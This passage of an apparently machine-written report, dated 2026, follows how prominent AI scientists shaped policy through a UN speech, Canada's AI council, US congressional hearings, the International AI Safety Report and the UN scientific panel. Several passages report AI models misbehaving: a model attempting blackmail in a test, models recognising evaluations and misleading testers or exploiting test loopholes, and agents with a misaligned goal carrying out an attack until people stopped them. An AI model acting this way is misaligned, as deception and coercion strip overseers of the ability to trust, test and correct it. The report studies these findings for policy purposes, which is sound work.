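Third, developers would monitor and report all security incidents. Bengio wanted a shared reporting system and a common definition of an incident. Without a common definition, each company could decide which of its failures counted as incidents.

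The last rule is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. Insurance would probably work best for incidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Insurers set prices using records of past losses, which don't exist for an AI catastrophe, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer as well.

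Bengio also disputed the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Kratsios had made nearly the same point for the White House that month, but Bengio added that governments shouldn't count on the companies to stop.

He did not say who would issue the licences, who would choose the experts or how dangerous a system would have to be before the rules applied. Those omissions are reasonable in a short speech, but governments would have to settle these questions before adopting any of his proposals. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council could impose such rules only if both allowed it.

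Some governments already had weaker versions of what he proposed. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to report serious incidents, and Illinois had passed its law on outside safety audits. All three came before the speech, so it can't have caused them, although Bengio may deserve some credit for how the European rules turned out. The voluntary White House accord, signed six days after he spoke, includes outside audits, but these are a much weaker check than having developers ask independent experts for permission to train a model.

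### Canada's national AI council

On 2 October 2026, nine days after the speech, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Bengio to a new 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026) reported that Carney would help set the council's agenda, especially where departments' responsibilities overlap. The appointment gives Bengio regular access to the prime minister, which few scientists have.

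The council's main job, however, is to advise on how to develop AI for All, the national strategy that Canada launched in June. The job Bengio described to the UN is not its main one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists faster adoption of AI, "national champions" and Canadian-controlled computing infrastructure among the subjects, followed by making AI safer and protecting democracy. Ministers and their departments remain responsible for policy decisions, so the council can only advise.

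Bengio will also have to persuade his colleagues. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment and governance, seems the most likely to share his priorities. Most of the others come from business, finance or government. They include the venture capitalist Jordan Jacobs, the former banker Louis Vachon, and John Graham, who runs the investment fund for Canada's public pensions. Nichols (2026) noted in *Federal government launches new national AI council* that two members had also served on the task force that advised on the original strategy. One of them, Patrick Pichette, had recommended that Canada aim to be the world's cheapest provider of safe data centres.

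BNN Bloomberg counted at least four AI advisory councils under Canada's Liberal government. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry in charge of AI policy, says the prime minister's new council will build on two existing groups. One of them, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, already has a mandate to advise on the risks of AI systems. The government could therefore send difficult questions about safety to that group and keep the new council focused on economic growth.

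So far Canada has done more for Bengio's research than for his proposed rules. Its funding for LawZero is a concrete outcome. His seat on the council gives him only access, and it is too early to know whether that access will produce results.

### Whether fame in machine learning is the right expertise

A common objection to both men is that skill in machine learning doesn't make anyone good at forecasting or at designing laws. A good example is Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later, and Hinton has accepted that he got the timing wrong. But he was right on the more important question of whether neural networks would work, and he studied them for decades while most of his field thought they were a dead end. He may be better at judging what a technique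 can eventually do than how quickly the world will change because of it, and a forecast of catastrophe requires both kinds of judgment.

Nor can officials settle the matter by deferring to prizes, since LeCun has the same Turing Award and disagrees.

Hinton mostly concedes the point about forecasting and says that he and everyone else are guessing. His case for caution needs only the weaker claim that nobody can show the risk is negligible. That claim is enough to justify funding safety research or making companies disclose more, but it isn't enough for a legislator like Buckson to decide which bill to write.

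Bengio partly answered this in his speech. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings of being a marketing stunt, and replied that "many independent experts" had validated the dangerous behaviour of recent AI agents, so he was not asking the Council to rely on his reputation alone. Their support helps establish what AI systems have done, which machine learning researchers are well placed to judge. On whether licensing would prevent the next incident, he relied on a comparison with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Regulators in those fields have decades of trials, crashes and reactor faults to learn from. People who have run such licensing systems would know better than Bengio how much of that experience carries over to AI.

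## Testimony and briefings in the US Congress

In 2023, Bengio asked the US Senate for much of what he would ask of the UN Security Council in 2026. Congress is the more useful audience in one respect, because it can pass laws that bind the American companies building most frontier models. It hears from scientists mainly at committee hearings.

A committee chair and the chair's staff choose most witnesses, and the minority party usually picks at least one. Staff look for people who know the subject, can explain it to non-specialists and will support the chair's case. Witnesses speak for only about five minutes before questions begin, so detailed proposals belong in the written statement, where aides drafting a bill can find them. In the spoken part, members can test witnesses and get experts to endorse, on the record, ideas the members already favour.

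For testimony to influence a bill, a member of Congress or an aide has to decide to use it. Once the member introduces the bill, a committee may consider it but more often lets it die. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that witnesses at two earlier hearings had argued that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, should not protect AI companies. By his account, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to that effect "based on that feedback", but it did not become law.

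### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Blumenthal made those remarks on 25 July 2023, when he chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. He wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws, enforceable laws". According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended. Axios (2023) previewed the hearing that morning as an appearance by Anthropic's chief executive "and two professors".

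Amodei had evidence that the professors could not have produced, from a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help people make biological weapons. They found that existing models could supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and Amodei expected models to supply all of them within two or three years. He recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and government specialists. He also wanted tighter control of the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to stored models, and public funding for research on how to test AI. He had no preference between a new agency and an existing one, as long as the tests came soon.

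Bengio asked for licences, independent audits, liability for harm and restrictions on systems that posed unacceptable risks. He thought the world should spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable, and he wanted several secure, non-profit laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defences against rogue AI. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) also proposed a treaty, a UN agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and strict rules or bans on some kinds of highly advanced AI until there was clear evidence that they were safe. He told the senators that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not explain the calculation.

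Russell wanted a new regulator, a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He also proposed a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. In his written statement, he called for licensing developers and registering their systems, and pointed out that restaurants need about ten permits to open (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

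His most original argument was for forcing companies to withdraw systems that break safety rules until they could prove the fault would never recur. He estimated that investors were putting $10 billion a month into start-ups pursuing human-level AI, which no government research budget could match. The threat of withdrawal would make companies spend their own money on understanding how their systems worked.

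Amodei, the executive, also faced questions that the professors didn't. Hawley spent his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic, which he put at $300 million and at least 10 per cent, and on whether Google might use Anthropic's model to hold people's attention. Amodei's position gave him better evidence about the models, but the questions about his company left him less time to discuss it. Bengio later made the case for academics, telling Senator Amy Klobuchar that many of them have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect.

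### What reached the framework and the later bill

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, six weeks after the hearing. The one-page text from Blumenthal's office included many of the witnesses' recommendations. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Two years later, the two senators introduced a much narrower bill on testing advanced AI, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

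| Recommendation | Who supported it in July 2023 | Framework, 2023 | Testing bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Bengio, Russell | Yes | Left to a later plan |
| Testing before release | All three | Yes, as a condition of a licence | Yes, but with no pass mark |
| A new regulator | Bengio, Russell | Yes | No, a seven-year programme in the Energy Department |
| Compulsory incident reports | All three, when Blumenthal suggested them | Yes | No |
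| A right to know when one is dealing with AI | Russell | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal of systems that break safety rules | Russell, Amodei | No | No |
| Export or supply-chain controls | Amodei | Yes | No |
| More money for safety research | All three | No | Only the testing programme itself |
| International safety rules | Bengio, Russell | No | No |

The professors' recommendations overlap with the framework, but so many people recommended licences that it is hard to credit any one of them. Blumenthal had endorsed licensing, outside audits, a new agency and disclosure of AI use in his opening statement, before any of the professors spoke. Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the same subcommittee in May. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, noted that its own director had suggested an agency "to license AI software" to a House committee in June.

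The framework left out most of the ideas that Blumenthal had not already listed, including Russell's forced withdrawals and Bengio's treaty. The main exception was export controls. Amodei had put the supply chain first among his recommendations, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Hawley had named national security as a priority in his opening statement. The hearing probably strengthened the chair's plans more than it changed them.

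Under the 2025 bill, anyone using more than 10^26 computing operations to develop a model would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme. They would also have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) on request. The penalty for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day. However, a developer that took part could still release its model after an alarming report, whereas Amodei had asked for tests that a model must pass.

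The bill addresses the scientists' main worry. It defines loss of control in detail and would require the department to advise Congress on whether AI might "pose existential threats to humanity". The department would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. A later draft bill from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a title with the same three section headings as the core of the testing bill. Blackburn had questioned the witnesses in July 2023.

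### The closed forums of autumn 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary hearings were not enough to prepare senators to legislate on AI. He and three other senators, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, held nine closed sessions called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023.

Business leaders dominated the first forum, on 13 September. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman, Sundar Pichai, Bill Gates and Jensen Huang attended, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers, including Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who studies how to audit AI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell were not there. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, all the guests raised their hands, though this did not commit them to any particular rule. Hawley stayed away and objected to senators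 meeting the industry in private.

The later forums attracted fewer senators and reporters than the first, but each covered a narrower subject and gave academics and campaigners more of the seats. Max Tegmark and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attended the second, on innovation. Bengio and Russell attended the eighth, on catastrophic risk, as did Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated.

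In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its most prominent proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year, a target set in 2021 by a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. On safety, the senators took up the scientists' question about testing by asking Senate committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. They did not propose licences or a new regulator.

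### Competition with China takes over

By 2025 most hearings on AI were about staying ahead of China, and experts who opposed regulation did well. An analyst from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, testified at three House hearings between April and June, and at two of them said Congress should stop states from regulating AI, at least temporarily. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The analyst had as much access as any scientist who warned of catastrophe, and the moratorium got further than the scientists' proposals before it failed. The effect of the analyst's testimony is as hard to show as the effect of theirs, because AI companies and Republican leaders also wanted a moratorium.

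In May 2025, Helen Toner argued to a House subcommittee that AI companies should be both protected and monitored. Her case suited the new priorities because the subcommittee was concerned with China stealing trade secrets. In the text that CSET published, she also told members that the companies planned to move beyond human-level AI to "superintelligence". She argued that AI at that level would transform the economy and the international order, even if the companies' timetables were too optimistic. A member who cared only about China could accept all of this without accepting any claim about extinction.

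On 25 June 2025 the scientists' warnings got considerable attention at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, although no academic scientist testified. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), lists as witnesses Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official from the advocacy group AI Policy Network. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said that nobody should release human-level AI until they knew it was safe.

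Beall described a race with China for economic and military advantage, and a race towards superintelligence that he called "humanity against time". He cited warnings from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners that people might lose control of superintelligence, and urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test for loss-of-control and weaponisation risks. Three months later the Hawley–Blumenthal bill proposed "standardized and classified testing" for a list of dangers that began with loss of control and weaponisation. This match is closer than any between the bill and the professors' advice in 2023, though it may only mean that the senators' staff and Beall had been talking to the same people.

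Clark's testimony was useful in a different way, because it let a member question Anthropic about its own published research. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked him about an experiment in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark tried to reassure him by describing safety testing, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". But the blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complained that Clark "constantly pulled back from the brink" when he could have told members how serious the danger was. If that is right, Anthropic's access to Congress came with pressure to sound like a company that expected to win the AI race.

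### The roundtable and Sanders's panel

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives, academics and companies that use AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Representative Min's office, described members of both parties raising their own fears. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Several members worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill people, but he wanted the government to "seriously fund" safety research. Both sceptics and worried scientists could support such funding, which the 2023 framework had left out.

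Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the use of AI in factories and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible rules.

Two weeks later, on 29 April, Bernie Sanders hosted the public panel at which he complained about the Senate's silence on extinction. Because he held it outside the committee system, he could invite scientists whom the majority might not have chosen, but no committee had to act on what they said. He invited Tegmark, David Krueger, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

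Broadband Breakfast reported that all four thought Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe was not overstated. Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI well above 20 per cent. Zeng argued that existing systems were dangerous because people overestimate what they understand. Xue called an AI race between China and America an "inaccurate narrative" and said the two countries had a shared interest in safety research. This directly answered the main argument at the previous year's hearings, but Xue was a government adviser, so members who distrusted Beijing had an obvious reason to discount it. The panel included no sceptic, so its agreement about Hinton's estimate is weak evidence of what scientists in general believe.

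### Briefings by campaign groups

Professors usually return to their universities after a hearing, but campaign groups can visit the same offices for months, explain the scientists' arguments to new staff and ask for support on a particular bill. Beall's group does this work in Washington, and he spoke at both the June 2025 hearing and the April 2026 roundtable.

Advocacy groups often count their briefings with lawmakers. ControlAI, which began in Britain and campaigns against superintelligence, had by its own count briefed more than 70 members of British legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. Such counts measure access to lawmakers. Each group decides what to count as a briefing, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't.

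In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal safety standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the scientists' open letters. Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which have members and reputations well beyond AI safety, also signed.

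### What became law

None of these hearings, forums or briefings had led to a federal law regulating frontier developers by the end of September 2026. One item in the 2023 framework became law in another form through the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Bengio had told Klobuchar in July 2023 that "counterfeiting humans" should carry penalties as heavy as counterfeiting money, and she later co-sponsored the act. But teenage victims and Melania Trump led the public campaign for it, and the act doesn't address catastrophic risk.

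Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their testing bill a year after introducing it. The bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, was working on a different AI bill. In the House, Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had proposed a compulsory kill switch, an idea similar to one Russell had suggested to the Senate in 2023.

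The most comprehensive proposal was the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would make large developers publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic had proposed and California already required. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that none of the bills had enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the danger a "hoax".

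Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord on 29 September. The same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

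## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report (the International Report) gives scientists much more control than testifying to Congress, where they depend on a committee chair to invite them and on members to use what they say. Governments asked for the report, but independent researchers write it, and no minister or company can veto any of its text.

The report dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work and gave him a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries found a "suitable long-term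 international home" for it. Britain was still providing it a year later.

### Who controls the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for writing the report. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, as can the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel is supposed to meet at least twice per edition to comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat look for agreement among its members, but if they can't find it, he decides. Members who still object can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their disagreement.

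The panel includes both scientists and officials. For the first full edition, Canada nominated its chief science adviser, the United States an official at the Department of Commerce, and Japan an executive at Sony. China nominated Zeng Yi, who later spoke on Sanders's panel at the Capitol.

Only one member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded a dissent in the interim edition of May 2024. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted more on education, democratic processes and human rights assessments. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) prints his objections near the back.

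The procedure also forbids the writers to recommend policies. They can report that a safeguard often fails, but can't tell a government to require a better one. Instead, they describe an "evidence dilemma" and leave the decision to governments. Officials who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

This restraint probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to sit on the same panel, since a government can accept that AI helps hackers without supporting any particular bill. But if a legislator was unsure what law to write, as Eric Buckson of Delaware was after hearing Hinton, he would find more than 200 pages on risks and safeguards but no proposed legislation.

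Describing what works without seeming to recommend it is also difficult. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report headed part of its summary with the claim that layering several safeguards "offers more robust risk management". IISD, a sustainable development think tank, then told its readers that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches".

Outside his work on the report, Bengio recommended licences to the Senate in 2023 and to the UN Security Council in 2026, and officials who heard him may assume that the report supports licences too. He tries to keep his roles as chair and researcher separate. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he spoke about the evidence as chair, but spoke only as a researcher when he said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement.

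### The climate panel's procedure

The UK government said that similar bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's principles. The IPCC's procedure differs most from the report's at the last step. Climate scientists draft a long assessment and a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates then review the summary line by line until nobody objects. The scientists can refuse wording that their chapters don't support, but they can't publish the summary without the governments' approval.

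A government that has approved a sentence about global warming can't easily call it alarmist later, and diplomats can use the agreed wording in treaty talks. However, one determined delegation can get a sentence weakened or removed, and a full round of climate assessments takes more than five years. On that timetable, the first AI report would have come out at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Approving a summary also doesn't commit a government to endorsing the report. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

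Bengio's writers finished their interim edition about six months after the Bletchley summit. They can publish findings that a government dislikes, but those findings don't commit anyone to anything. Each edition has a disclaimer that it doesn't speak for the governments that supported it, so a minister can praise it in a foreword and then ignore it. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the report as carefully crafted to establish both scientific and political consensus. The political consensus is doubtful, because governments agreed to the process but never to the findings.

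Other designs would give governments a formal role while leaving the science to scientists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that the UN's own panel on AI pair a council of 40 member states with a committee of experts.

### Five publications in 21 months

| Publication | Date | Contributors and subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts; no formal input from companies |
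| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts; companies comment on drafts |
| First key update | October 2025 | New abilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second key update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 experts; narrower range of risks |

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was out of date before it was published. Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which beat all earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. He advised readers to keep this in mind when reading all the risk assessments.

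By autumn, Bengio had concluded that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". He and his colleagues therefore published the first of two short "key updates" between the full editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

The updates are a good but partial answer to the complaint that a report by a hundred experts takes too long to write. The second full report covered evidence published before December 2025, so a minister who consulted it after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been reading about models from the previous year.

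### What changed between editions

The clearest change is in how much work AI systems can do alone. In May 2024 the report described the best models as able to write short computer programs. In October 2025 it gave their 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes on half its attempts. This had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours in about a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave a smaller figure, saying that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The two figures don't conflict, because a model that must succeed reliably can only manage shorter tasks than one that may fail half the time. Both showed rapid growth, and models have since gone well beyond them.

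In the October update, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models solved over 60 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. But they also cited an analysis that found up to 35 per cent word-for-word overlap with the test problems, a sign that models had memorised some of them in training.

The evidence on biological weapons also changed. In 2024 the report listed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks that could emerge and noted that researchers disagreed about how likely they were. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added safeguards to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make such a weapon. The timing fits Amodei's 2023 forecast to the Senate, but the finding is weaker than his forecast because the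 tests didn't establish that the models would provide such help.

The most awkward change for policy is in testing. The October update described a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers. Four months later, the International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The pre-release tests that Bengio, Russell and Amodei wanted from the Senate may still be worth requiring, but passing them now proves less than the three men probably hoped.

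Bengio told Transformer that several worries had been "only theoretical until this year". On loss of control, however, the February report judged that existing systems still lacked the necessary abilities. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had "all c[ome] together" in the Hugging Face attack. The attack makes the February judgement much less reassuring, but doesn't strictly refute it, because the judgement concerned systems that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control, and people did stop OpenAI's agents.

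These findings are more definite than one might expect from a committee, but other passages are as bland as critics of consensus writing fear. The interim edition concluded that "a wide range of possible outcomes appears possible even in the near future", which is hard to dispute and of little use for planning a budget. The writers could reply that they disagreed about the future and that the rules require them to report disagreement. In 2026 they tried to be more specific by adding forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

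### The choice of writers and the companies' comments

Bengio picks the writers, and he has included some who are more sceptical of AI's dangers than he is. Several of those he chose for 2026 work at organisations that concentrate on severe risks from AI, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. But he also chose Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, and kept Kapoor's colleague Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. The two are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. Both had also worked on the first full report, to which Princeton's technology policy centre contributed (Ali, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, 2025). Yann LeCun, the most famous sceptic, isn't among the named contributors to any of the three main editions, though he may have turned down an invitation.

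Critics have a stronger case against the report's choice of subjects than against its choice of people. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced systems, and drops the earlier coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio has defended the narrower scope by saying that careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel would cover the broader questions. The 2026 edition still discusses sexual deepfakes, job losses and people's reliance on companion chatbots, but a minister who reads nothing else could conclude that scientists no longer worry much about discrimination.

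Company influence is harder to judge. For the interim report, Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, although the panel included Japan's nominee, who was from Sony. He then invited companies to contribute evidence, because they were driving progress and publishing much of the research on risks. Fourteen firms commented on the first full report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. For the second, OpenAI joined them and the number rose to 18.

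The UK government denied that industry or governments had any influence over the first full report, but in the same paragraph it thanked industry leaders for "valuable input" and said the writers had included feedback "where needed". Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control. The evidence suggests the writers kept control, because companies have no vote and about 30 civil society groups also commented on the 2026 draft. But readers can't tell which sentences changed at a company's request, because the editions name the companies without printing their comments. The IPCC, by contrast, publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

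The companies' larger advantage is that they produce much of the evidence. Many sources in the International AI Safety Report have an asterisk, which marks anything published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors working at one. The finding about biological weapons rests on what three developers reported about their own tests. The finding that attackers with ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time also comes from developers' figures. Outside experts can decide how to describe such results, but they depend on the companies to produce many of them.

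### How governments have used it

Bengio presented the report's interim edition at the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and the first full edition at the Paris summit in February 2025. He released the second just before the February 2026 summit in India. A minister from each host country wrote a foreword.

Panel members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has done so with a page titled *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which summarises the second edition and names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency.

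Summits and government web pages showed officials the findings, but this is closer to access than to uptake. The forewords give a little evidence of what ministers took from the findings. In 2026 India's Ashwini Vaishnaw highlighted tests of models, thresholds for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises stronger safeguards if a model passes a threshold. He added fair access to data and computing power, a major concern for India. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, wrote that shared understanding would "build trust, enable adoption". Both ministers could support the report without changing their priorities.

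A law, code or national strategy that relied on the report for a particular point would be stronger evidence of influence, though its drafters might have reached the same decision from other sources. Because the report may not make recommendations, it contains no model clause for drafters to copy, which makes its influence harder to trace. A legislator could borrow its definition of loss of control or cite the weakness of pre-release tests, but would still have to decide how to respond.

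News coverage reached well beyond the countries that build frontier models, but it is weak evidence of official use. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* told German readers that existing safeguards were inadequate. China's state-owned China Daily quoted the lead writer Stephen Clare urging policymakers to understand a "potentially quite wild situation". The Chinese coverage and China's continued place on the panel suggest that the Chinese government was comfortable with the project.

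### The United States declines to back the second report

When the second full report came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. The US had been involved until quite late. In July 2025, the British list of panel members still named a lawyer from the Department of Commerce as the American nominee. The November update counted 30 countries, and the February edition lists 29, all but the United States.

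Bengio said that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. Neither he nor the Commerce Department explained why. The government may have objected to the content, but its general retreat from international bodies seems a more likely reason. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. It and Paraguay also cast the only votes against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

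Bengio would have preferred as broad a consensus as possible, but he did not need American approval to publish. His procedure allowed the US only to withdraw its name, whereas the climate panel's would have let it hold up the summary or bargain over its wording. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT stayed on as writers, and the largest American developers still commented on the draft. The withdrawal probably hurt the report's chances of being used more than its content, because the US government, which has the most power over those developers, no longer had a nominee responsible for promoting the findings in Washington.

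## United Nations bodies and talks between Western and Chinese scientists

Scientists have two other international channels that, like the International Report, can work without American approval. They advise every member state at once through the UN. Senior Western and Chinese researchers also agree on joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings.

### How the UN got a scientific panel

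In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI. Academics such as Zeng Yi served on it with officials and with executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In their final report in September 2024, the members proposed an international scientific panel to regularly assess AI's abilities and risks. Governments endorsed the idea the same month, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

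The advisory body's recommendation can be traced to an outcome, which is unusual for a group of advisers. But outside experts share the credit with AI companies, since one of the body's two chairs, James Manyika, was a Google executive. The proposal also predated the body, as von der Leyen had asked for a global panel a month before Guterres appointed the advisers.

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's technology office, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments. The General Assembly voted on all 40 as a single list, so countries could not reject individual candidates. Ukraine abstained, and its representative complained that the expert nominated by Russia helped run a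 state-owned bank.

The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate anyone, because its job is to summarise existing research. Her objection applies better to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the meeting of governments that receives the panel's work, although the Dialogue can't bind the United States either.

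America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominations from the US.

Some supporters also made demands. China wanted the panel to treat help for poorer countries as a "core issue", and Britain asked the members to publish rules for how they would write reports and handle disagreements. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The International Report deals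 with this conflict by giving Bengio the last word, which would be harder to defend in a body that answers to 193 countries.

### What the panel has published

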